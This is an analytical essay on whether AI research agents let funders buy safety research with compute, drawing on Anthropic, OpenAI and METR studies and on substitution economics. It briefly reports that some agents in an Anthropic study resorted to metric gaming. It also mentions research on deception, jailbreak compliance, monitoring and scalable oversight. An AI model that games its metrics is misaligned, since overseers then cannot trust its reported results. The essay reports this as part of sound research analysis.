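# Whether AI research agents turn AI safety's shortage of researchers into a shortage of compute

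## The claim and what it rests on

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Safety researchers work at the frontier laboratories (the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) and at outside groups, which own no frontier model and include nonprofits, universities, smaller companies and public institutes. Charitable foundations pay for much of the outside work, and most of that money goes to salaries. Supporters of the field have long said that good researchers are its scarcest resource.

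AI research agents may change what money for AI safety can buy. An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out research steps by itself, such as reading papers, writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. When its job is to make AI systems behave as intended, its makers call it an automated alignment researcher. Funders can pay for an agent's work by the hour or by the token, a fragment of text that AI companies count to measure use. If agents can do what safety researchers do, the shortage of researchers becomes a shortage of computing power, or compute, which funders can buy.

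In its strong form, the claim is that money buys compute, compute runs agents, and agents stand in for the missing researchers, so research output rises with the budget. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, comes close to this claim in saying that thousands of agents in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, by a member of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, describes a similar future with many thousands of copies of a system, each about as productive as a top researcher at a frontier laboratory. Its author also asks what would have to be true for this to work, including whether any safety method could turn a billion dollars of compute into predictable gains in safety. The author expects that some methods will scale in that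 way, while others depend on a clever insight that gives one small improvement and then no more, however much anyone spends.

In the weak form of the claim, agents take over some tasks and people move to the rest. Wen and colleagues argue for this too, and more directly. They write that an hour a researcher spends on a well-specified problem is an hour not spent on "the vaguer, riskier bets ...", so handing well-specified problems to agents frees people for the vague ones. The Apollo author expects researchers to spend their time writing up projects that are clear enough to hand to an agent, and judging the results.

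A funder who believes the strong form should shift most new money from salaries to compute. If the weak form is true, that compute could produce less than the funder expected, because people still have to choose the problems and check the answers, and those people may become scarcer as each of them directs more work. The strong form could also be true for some kinds of research and the weak form for others.

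### What safety researchers do, and which parts an agent might do

AI safety includes several kinds of research. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. In red-teaming, researchers attack a model to find inputs that make it misbehave. Monitoring means watching a model's actions, usually with a second model, and flagging the harmful ones. Interpretability researchers try to work out from a model's internal computations why it produces its outputs. Control covers measures meant to keep a model from doing damage even if it is trying to. Alignment research proper is the search for ways to give a model the intended aims in the first place. One part of it, conceptual alignment research, relies on arguments that neither experiment nor formal proof can settle.

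The Apollo author divides the automation of this work into two kinds. In pipeline automation, people design a procedure and an AI system executes it at scale. Interpretability has many such tasks. For example, once researchers have found a model's internal features, a language model can label each one by looking at the inputs that activate it. In research automation, the AI system comes up with the ideas as well as executing them. The author expects this to arrive in steps, with agents first managing well-scoped projects of 30 minutes, then 4 hours, then poorly scoped projects of 8 hours or more, and finally projects of months. The work becomes both longer and vaguer over these steps, but length and vagueness don't have to increase together.

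In the set-up that Wen and colleagues built, each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with ready-made code for training and running models. The agent proposes a hypothesis, designs an experiment that needs little compute to see whether the idea is worth pursuing, writes the code and starts a training run, which takes less than two hours because the models are small. It analyses the output and sends its predictions to a remote server, which returns a score. Then it posts its findings to a forum that the other agents read, stores its code where they can fetch it, and starts again.

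Most agents in use at the laboratories work less independently. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts agent use by the company's researchers into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January 2026. By August, technical help and the supervision of training runs had also grown noticeably. High-level planning remained a very small share of what the agents wrote.

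### Two kinds of compute, two kinds of task

An AI research agent uses computing power in two ways. Inference compute runs the agent itself, a large model that processes tokens each time it reads a paper or writes a line of code. Experiment compute runs the training and tests that the agent sets up. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study by Wen and colleagues, gives the cost of the work as the sum of the two, tokens plus model training.

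The split matters because it varies so much with the research. An agent that reads through transcripts looking for signs of deception needs inference and little else. An agent that tests a new training method needs chips for every trial, and if the method has to work on a frontier model, the trials may cost far more than the agent. Doubling the number of agents then achieves little unless the chips for their experiments double too. According to OpenAI, by mid-August 2026 the median member of its research organisation, ranked by agent use, was consuming more than $600 a day in inference alone at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The company also called compute a "gating factor" for progress, one that may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

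The other distinction is between outcome-gradable and fuzzy tasks. Wen and colleagues call a task outcome-gradable when a score can measure its success automatically. Their own task qualified because they measured how much of the performance gap between a weak model and a strong one a training method can close when only the weak model supplies the supervision. A score of 0 means no improvement over the weak model, and 1 means the gap is closed completely. A fuzzy task has no clear, agreed test. An example is deciding whether a proposed research project is worth a year of work, where even judging the answer takes expertise.

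Agents are better at outcome-gradable work because of how companies train them. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), explained why in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. Code either runs or fails, which gives a training signal that is hard to fake. A rater who approves of a white paper teaches the model to write white papers that raters like, which is a different skill from carrying out the plan in the paper. The feature that makes a task easy to learn also makes its results easy to check, so agents are worse at fuzzy work and their results on it are harder to check. This counts against the strong form of the claim, because Anthropic's own view is that alignment research, unlike research on making models more capable, often requires solving fuzzy problems. Anthropic picked the gap-closing problem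 because it is unusually well suited to automation, and even there some agents resorted to metric gaming, which means raising the score without achieving what it was meant to measure.

### What funders have been paying for

Cotra led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking for technical AI safety in 2024. In the same interview, recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026, she said that more than 80 percent of "our grant money" goes to salaries, paying people to think, do research, analyse policy and advocate. She said that in a few years AI systems might be better than most of the foundation's human grantees, and that most of the money should then buy API credits (prepaid use of an AI company's models) or rented time on chips for "a similar distribution of activities". Open Philanthropy was already paying for ChatGPT subscriptions and API credits for many grantees.

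This is a spoken estimate from someone who knew the accounts, and it is good evidence about where the money went. It is weaker evidence of a shortage of researchers. A field can spend four fifths of its money on salaries because people are the scarce input, or just because, until recently, only people could do the thinking. Not all of the 80 percent is a candidate for conversion into compute either, because it includes policy analysis and advocacy, and Cotra expects agents to do worse at jobs further from machine-learning research and software engineering. She does think that a big chunk of technical safety research is close to both, and says that the people she knows who get large speed-ups from AI are safety researchers.

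### From the 2023 plan to the 2026 agents

The idea of using compute to produce safety research has a fairly definite public starting point. On 5 July 2023, in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced a new team and pledged it a fifth of the compute OpenAI had then secured. The team would work on superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, which people would be unable to supervise reliably. Its goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then "use vast amounts of compute to scale our efforts" and align superintelligence step by step. The team was hiring a lot of people in the meantime. A few weeks later, on AXRP's podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike put the plan more bluntly, saying they would train the automated researcher and then ask it to figure out how to align superintelligence.

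An obvious objection is that people would need to trust the automated researcher before relying on its advice about trust. OpenAI anticipated this, and most of its announcement concerns how to align that first system. It proposed a training method for tasks where people struggle to judge the output, a search for bad behaviour and suspicious internals, and a final test in which the team would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. The Apollo author adds that "solve alignment" is too vague an instruction, and that people who have not already thought hard about what a good plan looks like may be unable to recognise one. Even so, the approach spread. Cotra said in her interview that the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had AI doing a growing share of the safety work.

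Leike also co-wrote the Anthropic study, which opens with the sentence "Today's alignment progress is bottlenecked by human researchers." (A bottleneck, here and below, is the input on which one more dollar would add most to research output.) Wen and colleagues say that they have far more exciting directions than people to pursue them, and that they built an agent that "turns compute into alignment progress". The ambition is the same as in 2023, but the order of work has changed. The OpenAI team planned to build and validate a general human-level researcher before scaling up. The Anthropic team took a model the company already had, Claude Opus 4.6, and scaled it up on one problem chosen to suit it. Anthropic says explicitly that the result does not make frontier models "general-purpose alignment scientists".

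That opening sentence describes the situation at a company with a great many chips. A university group with three good students and no cluster might name a different bottleneck. The authors also think the constraint is already moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can try to score well on without gaming them, which for now also takes skilled people.

### How far research agents had come by late 2026

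In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a measure of how much of their research AI now does. OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every workday of human labor. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work people hand over, not how many people the agents could replace. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight human hours had needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role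 in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. At AL4 the AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 (close collaboration) or above, and none was at AL5.

Both companies were measuring themselves, and Anthropic used its own product to do so. According to Vlădescu (2026), in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași*, one Claude agent went through internal messages and documents to identify about 15,000 tasks, a second system investigated how staff and AI had done each one, and a third assigned the level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledged the risk in having AI rate AI's work and the lack of any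 standard method. On the Apollo author's ladder, OpenAI's intern has gone well past the eight-hour rung in task length but not in vagueness, since its tasks are by definition well defined.

An internal Anthropic study of 16 October, summarised by a Russian technology site in *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), reported that interactive agents logged six times as many hours in August as the employees operating them. Reading everything the agents produced could have taken more than half the working week in some teams, and employees named checking and coordination as growing limits. The share of beginners among new technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent between January 2025 and June 2026, but agents may not be the cause, because the company was also growing and reorganising.

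METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first detailed look from outside the company. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks on the investigation. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Much of the gain came from people using AI as a research assistant. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reads the report as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important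 contributions to model training on its own.

So the best outside estimate is a doubling, and it comes mainly from people working with agents, which is the weak form of the claim. Anthropic's staff reported being about twelve times as productive with the best internal model as they were unaided. Such self-reports deserve little weight. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that the staff survey provided little information about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are poorly calibrated when answering such surveys. But the gap between twelve and two might also be real, if people finish their own tasks much faster and then wait for something else. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks significant enough to stop further acceleration, though readers cannot fully check that finding because Anthropic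 redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The assessment also concerns how fast models become more capable, which researchers can measure with many automatic scores, so a doubling there need not mean a doubling in safety research.

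## How to test whether compute can replace researchers

A funder can test the claim on one research group at a time. The group's work draws on three inputs: human judgment, AI labor and experiment compute. Human judgment is the time of people who can choose a problem, design a study and tell a sound result from a bad one. AI labor is the work of the agents, which the group buys as inference compute. The funder asks how much good research an extra dollar spent on each input would add. The input where it would add the most is the bottleneck. If that is AI labor or experiment compute, spending on compute will add more good research than spending the same amount on another salary, at least for now.

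The answer changes with time and with spending. When the price of tokens halves, a dollar buys twice as much AI labor, and a new model may do work that only people could do a year earlier. Each further agent also adds less than the one before if the number of people and chips stays the same. So the funder has to repeat the test when prices or abilities change, and after any large purchase.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) studies how strongly AI speeds up AI research and proposes a cheap survey that a safety funder could also use. Research managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, with twice the compute and the same researchers, and with twice both. A manager who expects 60 percent more progress from doubling the researchers and 10 percent more from doubling the compute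 is probably short of people. A funder would have to ask separately about agents and about chips for experiments, and compare each gain with its cost, since doubling a staff of ten costs far more than doubling a small token budget. The answers would still be guesses, with the same weaknesses as the staff surveys that METR criticised. Giving teams random amounts of labor and compute would produce better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues expect that to be expensive, and suggest using AI labor instead of human labor to reduce the cost.

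A group that divides its budget perfectly has no bottleneck in this sense, because one more dollar adds the same amount wherever it is spent. Few grant-funded groups manage this. A grant may cover salaries but not chips, hiring can take months, and a budget that was sensible a year ago may be wrong at today's prices.

### A time budget

Suppose a project takes 100 hours of a researcher's time: 20 to choose and design it, 50 to build and run it, and 30 to check the results. If agents take over all the building and running, the project still takes 50 human hours, so the researcher can finish twice as many projects. Faster agents wouldn't increase that gain, because building and running already take no human time. For a tenfold gain, the time spent choosing, designing and checking would also have to fall from 50 hours to 10.

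Checking could also take longer, because the researcher didn't write the code and so doesn't know it as well. If checking takes 60 hours instead of 30, the project needs 80 human hours and output per researcher rises by only a quarter. If it takes 80 hours, output per researcher doesn't rise at all. The reading load that Anthropic's internal study found in some of its teams suggests that this is a practical worry.

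The example assumes that every project needs a fixed number of human hours, but in practice researchers can vary this somewhat. With cheap agents, a group can spend less time choosing between ideas, try twenty and keep the best. This suits the problem Wen and colleagues gave their agents, because a server scored every attempt. It suits work that is hard to score automatically much less, because someone has to read all twenty results to find the best.

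### The substitution formula

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a number called the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A standard formula for output Y from human judgment H and AI labor A is

Y = [a·H^r + (1−a)·A^r]^(1/r)

Here a is a weight between 0 and 1, r determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity is 1/(1−r). If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits output no matter how much of the other is available.

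If a = 0.5 and H = 1, output is 1 when A is 1, whatever the elasticity. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5, and raising A to 100 increases output to (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, and the same increase in A raises output only to 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 1.98, and output stays below 2 however many agents the group adds.

With the same numbers, the best use of the next dollar depends on the elasticity. At A = 100 and an elasticity of 0.5, one more unit of judgment adds 10,000 times as much output as one more unit of AI labor. At an elasticity of 2, it adds only about 8 times as much. If a unit of judgment costs 100 times as much as a unit of AI labor, the funder should buy judgment when the elasticity is 0.5 and AI labor when it is 2.

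These results also depend on where the group starts. Setting both inputs to 1 with equal weights describes a balanced group. A group with plenty of good ideas but nobody to code them might start at H = 10 and A = 1. Raising A to 100 would then multiply its output by ten, even with an elasticity of 0.5. Large early gains from agents therefore don't rule out a hard limit later.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips, uses the same formula with equal weights. Its scarce input is compute and its plentiful one is AI labor, but the arithmetic is identical. The note gives the highest output that is possible when the scarce input stays at 1 and the other grows without limit:

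| r | Elasticity | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | no limit |

A survey about doublings can't detect small differences in elasticity just below 1, even though they have large consequences. From a balanced start, doubling one input raises output by 37 percent if the elasticity is 0.67 and by 41 percent if it is 0.91, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell the two apart. The survey can show what a group is short of today, but it is nearly useless for predicting what a hundred times as many agents would do.

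Tadepalli (2026) reaches a similar limit in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* by dividing research into tasks. Agents can do a share s of the tasks, measured by the work hours the tasks take, and only people can do the rest. As agents take over tasks, people move to those that remain. If AI labor were unlimited, output could reach at most (1−s)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the people would produce alone, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ = 0, tasks are needed in fixed proportions, so automating half of the work at most doubles output, as in the time budget. With half of the work automated, the limit rises to about 6 times at Tadepalli's central value of σ, 0.61, and about 59 times at 0.83, the top of his range.

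Buying more agents moves a group closer to this limit. Only agents that can do new kinds of task will raise it, and a funder can't buy those until somebody builds them. Such agents may come quickly. Tadepalli uses the growth in the length of task that AI models can complete to estimate that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. But he ranks tasks only by how long they take a skilled person. Deciding whether a project deserves a year of work might take an afternoon, so in his model an agent that can write code for a day could already do it. His estimate is therefore more believable for building and running experiments than for choosing them.

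### Adding agents or multiplying people

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a 2025 forum post, describes two views of how AI will contribute to alignment research. In the additive view, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research. People do some of it, AI does more, and only the total matters. In the multiplicative view, people become research managers and the agents resemble their graduate students. Output depends on how well the managers can direct and judge the work, so a manager who understands the problem better gets more out of every agent.

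If the additive view is right, most research done now adds little, because agents will soon do far more of it. It would then make sense to prepare to get safe work out of powerful models, or to campaign for a pause that gives later, faster research time to finish. If the multiplicative view is right, the understanding people build now becomes more valuable as the number of agents grows. The post uses a tenfold gain as an illustration, not an estimate. It also recommends working on ambitious ideas that the next generation of models is unlikely to make obsolete.

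Adding people and agents together corresponds to an infinite elasticity in the formula. An elasticity of 1 gives a form of the multiplicative view, in which the inputs multiply each other but each has diminishing returns. Output still has no upper limit, so a funder who accepts this view can still expect a great deal from compute. Compute is a poor substitute for researchers if the elasticity is below 1.

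Tadepalli gives a good reason to doubt the additive view, in which researchers' contributions simply sum. If that view were right, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible, and I agree when the research depends on an unusual idea. It is less implausible for a problem with an automatic score, where a thousand mediocre attempts may include a good one that people can find by its score. The additive view is therefore most accurate for outcome-gradable tasks, though people still have to choose the task and design the score. Fuzzy tasks fit the multiplicative view better. One person who replied to the post says language models help them only with questions whose answers they almost know already, because several convincing wrong answers usually come before a right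 one.

Another reply disputed what the multiplicative view implies for work done now. Its author doubted that expert supervision would remain the bottleneck for long, and expected the main problem to be that people could not safely use the most capable models. The best preparation would then be scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check unaided. Examples are monitoring a model's written reasoning or internal activity, formal verification, and debate between models. Better oversight would let people use more powerful models "for the same chance of catastrophe", and would help with every research problem.

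A sceptic in the discussion objected that nobody can hold that chance constant, because experts' estimates of it range from 0.0001 percent to 99 percent. The sceptic added that narrowing the range would require the basic research that the reply had ranked second. The defender answered that the comparison should be between particular plans for using particular models, and that one could ask whether a safety team is equally worried by both plans. This rule is usable, but it depends on the team's judgment, so it still requires people who understand the problem.

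The same defender named three kinds of work to do before agents take over much of the research. The first is work that lets people use agents safely, such as scalable oversight. The second is work that agents will not speed up much, such as very conceptual research and policy. The third is work that a few years of human effort could make easy to automate, such as the theoretical research of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). This last kind gives funders a reason to pay salaries now so that they can use compute later.

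### What researchers have measured

The best-known attempt to measure how well labor and compute replace each other in AI research is Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to staff. If a company responds to such a change by using a lot more compute per employee, the two are substitutes. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted a line relating the logarithm of compute per employee to the logarithm of the ratio of wages to chip prices. The slope of that line is the elasticity of substitution, which they estimated at 2.58.

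They then assumed that research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as computing power got cheaper. This assumption gives an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding research labor achieves nothing without also running more large experiments.

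An elasticity of 2.58 would make compute limits a minor problem for automated research, and an elasticity of zero would make them decisive, but neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this comes close to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed. The fixed ratio also means that the estimate of zero, which holds training compute constant, holds research compute constant too, so only changes in headcount determine it. The estimate of 2.58 falls to 1.49 in the data from 2020 onwards, with a margin of error that easily includes 1, and to 0.89 with another way of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar,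 but an elasticity below 1 would make compute and researchers complements rather than substitutes.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Other work uses estimates from elsewhere in the economy. Tadepalli's 0.61 comes from a model of AI automation by Epoch AI, and such models rely partly on studies of how capital replaces labor across the economy. Forethought cites an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing. If that value held for AI research, a fixed supply of chips would limit any speed-up to about six times.

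Forethought argues that the elasticity is higher in AI research, probably between 0.83 and 1. Most factory studies observed roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labor to capital, while automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. Those studies also compared larger and smaller workforces, not ordinary workers with smarter or faster ones. AI researchers can run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and write more efficient code so that the same chips run more tests, while factories have few equivalent options. Forethought's best argument concerns large experiments. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years. If such experiments were indispensable, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and according to Forethought it has not. This is a good reason to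 doubt an elasticity near zero, but it does not establish a value close to 1, which rests on the author's judgment and conversations with AI researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues also look at how better AI affects research as a whole. They measure AI ability with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their rough calculation, AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by 15 percent. Anthropic staff reported being four times as productive with a model from spring 2026. The index had risen about 16 points in little more than a year, so the reported gain comes to about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be growing. So for AI research in general, better agents do not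 yet make up for a fixed supply of people and chips.

None of these estimates comes from safety research.

### Does safety research need fewer chips?

Many supporters of automating safety research think it depends less on compute for experiments than capability research, which aims to make models more powerful. Some safety problems need only theory, and the field has long seemed short of people rather than chips. If they are right, cheap AI labor should help safety research more, because capability researchers will run out of chips for their experiments sooner. They hope safety research could then keep pace with capability research, or gain on it, as agents speed up both.

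Safety research spends a larger share of its money on salaries than capability research does. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models, while Cotra put the share at 80 percent or more for her foundation's grants. Suppose agents did half of the salaried work in both kinds of research, at no cost, and all other spending stayed the same. A capability project that used to cost 100 dollars would cost 83, and a safety project would cost 60. The same money would buy 1.2 times as much capability research and 1.7 times as much safety research.

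That comparison probably understates how much compute safety research needs. The 80 percent includes policy work and advocacy, which need no experiments. The figure also describes outside groups, which may spend little on chips because they have had to choose projects that don't need a frontier model. With access to one, a group might choose different projects and need many more chips.

Tests of finished models fit the argument best. An agent can try thousands of attacks on a model, or compare several monitors on the same set of recorded actions, without training anything. Success is often easy to recognise, since an attack either gets the forbidden output or fails. Running the model under test also costs money, but the money goes on inference, which a group can buy in small amounts. Labelling internal features that someone has already extracted from a model is similar, provided there is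 a good way to test the labels.

Research on new training methods needs little compute only while the models are small. The models in the study by Wen and colleagues were small, but a laboratory wants to know whether a method works on the model it is about to release. Whitfill and Wu account for this in their second calculation by including a factor for how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size test. Safety researchers may often be unable to rely on small tests, because a small model may not be capable of the behaviour they want to prevent, such as deceiving a competent overseer. OpenAI's 2023 plan to test its methods on deliberately misaligned models faces the same difficulty. If those models have to be close to the frontier for the test to be fair, training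 them needs as much compute as capability research.

Conceptual research may gain the least from cheap AI labor, although this argument implies it should gain the most because it needs almost no compute for experiments. Agents can cheaply produce arguments about what a safe superintelligence would look like, but nobody can run a test to find the good ones, and the few people able to judge them can read only so many. A larger token budget mostly gives those people more to read, because the shortage is of human judgment.

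## What an hour of automated research costs and buys

Anthropic has published the costs of two studies in which AI agents did alignment research, one from April 2026 and one from August. Both studies suited agents because the models under study were small and a program scored every attempt. Their costs are therefore probably near the low end for automated safety research.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

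The gap-closing problem that Wen and colleagues gave their agents in April is called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels examples, and a stronger model learns from those labels, including the wrong ones. Researchers use this setup to study, on a small scale, how people could supervise future AI systems smarter than themselves. They hope the strong model will learn the intended task despite the errors and outperform the weak model.

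The share of the gap that the student closes is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's score, S is the strong model's score after learning from the teacher, and C is the strong model's score after learning from correct labels. If W is 60 percent and C is 80 percent, an S of 65 percent gives a PGR of 0.25. An S of 80 percent gives a PGR of 1, which means that the teacher's mistakes did not lower the strong model's score. PGR is negative when the strong model scores below its teacher.

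The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, two open models with about half a billion and four billion parameters. In the main task, the student had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best one reached a PGR of 0.23. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had already tried several changes to weak-to-strong training with a Qwen model of the same size, and most didn't help.

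Nine agents then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 agent-hours. Each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. (Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score.) The best method had a PGR of 0.97. The run cost about $18,000 in tokens and model training, or $22 per agent-hour.

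The two authors' week of work would have cost $16,800, assuming eight-hour days and the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in its August study. The agents cost about the same but scored much higher. Part of the difference in scores comes from the rules. The authors were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many attempts as they liked to the scoring server. The scores are noisy, so the best of many is usually a little too high.

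### From small models to a production model

Wen and colleagues also tried the agents' two best methods on new data, where the student had to judge whether solutions to math and coding problems were correct. They allowed themselves to adjust only the methods' settings. According to Anthropic, the best method reached 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much weaker on code.

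A harder test applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, combines that estimate with the strong model's initial preference to produce corrected labels, and trains the strong model on them. It then repeats the process with the improved model. The best version raised the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Sonnet's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The authors suspect they caused this by asking the model for only a one-letter answer, without letting it reason first.

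Anthropic describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify the method tested as one that had scored 0.78 on the small models. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tested in production. One failed trial is weak evidence about the agents' other methods. It does mean that the $18,000 bought a method for two small models, and that showing it to be useful on a large one would cost extra.

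### Repairing ten kinds of misbehaviour

In Anthropic's other studies, agents had the more practical job of stopping a model from misbehaving in a particular way. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that starts with a single example of bad behaviour. It guesses what kinds of question trigger the behaviour and generates harmful and harmless examples of each. Then it fine-tunes the model repeatedly, adjusting the data mix and settings after each attempt. People fixed this procedure in advance, so A3 is closer to an automated pipeline than to an automated researcher. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 68 to 42 percent on an outside benchmark, with little change in general ability. On Llama-3.1-8B, the failure rate fell by only a little over 2 points. That model lost its general abilities so easily that the agent devoted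 85 percent of the training data to preserving them.

The August study gave agents much more freedom. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, picked ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking, hallucination and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, they chose an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters with plenty of room to improve.

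Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five research agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. Another model checked the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent started again.

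The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the program calculated how far the method had closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. It then took the geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 90 percent of one gap and 10 percent of the other scores 30 percent, and a method that fails to improve the model's result on one of them scores zero.

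The agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, according to Anthropic. On each failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. It usually also did better under Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour in another. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is better evidence of transfer than the April study produced, although the original models had only a few billion parameters, so even the larger ones are small by commercial standards.

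All ten winning methods also lowered scores on IFEval, a test of how precisely a model follows instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. A company might not accept that loss in a product. Chen and colleagues had a rule against methods that damaged general ability, but they used so few test questions that it could catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

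Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in the field and had each published on at least one of the failures. The researchers could spend up to eight hours on each idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea.

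Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a like-for-like comparison. The researchers submitted each idea once and never saw how it performed, while the agents learned from every score. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 methods, so luck inflates it. Researchers at frontier laboratories, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better.

Anthropic's figures for deception make the difference between the agents and the researchers look larger than it was. The agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the researchers 20 percent, but the 20 percent is an average over six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method performed only 20 percent better than the best of those proposals. Both also had the same central idea, to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked plainly.

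In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is the best evidence so far that agents can do useful alignment work on a production-grade model. The trial may have succeeded where the April transfer failed because the agent worked on that model directly. But the same Petri audit guided the search and measured the result. The audit also covered only ten failures, so the 2,400 examples could not replace Anthropic's full alignment training.

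### The price of one search

Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour in inference, compared with the $150 an hour they paid researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost at most $960 in inference. If each agent uses one H200 throughout, they also use 240 chip-hours.

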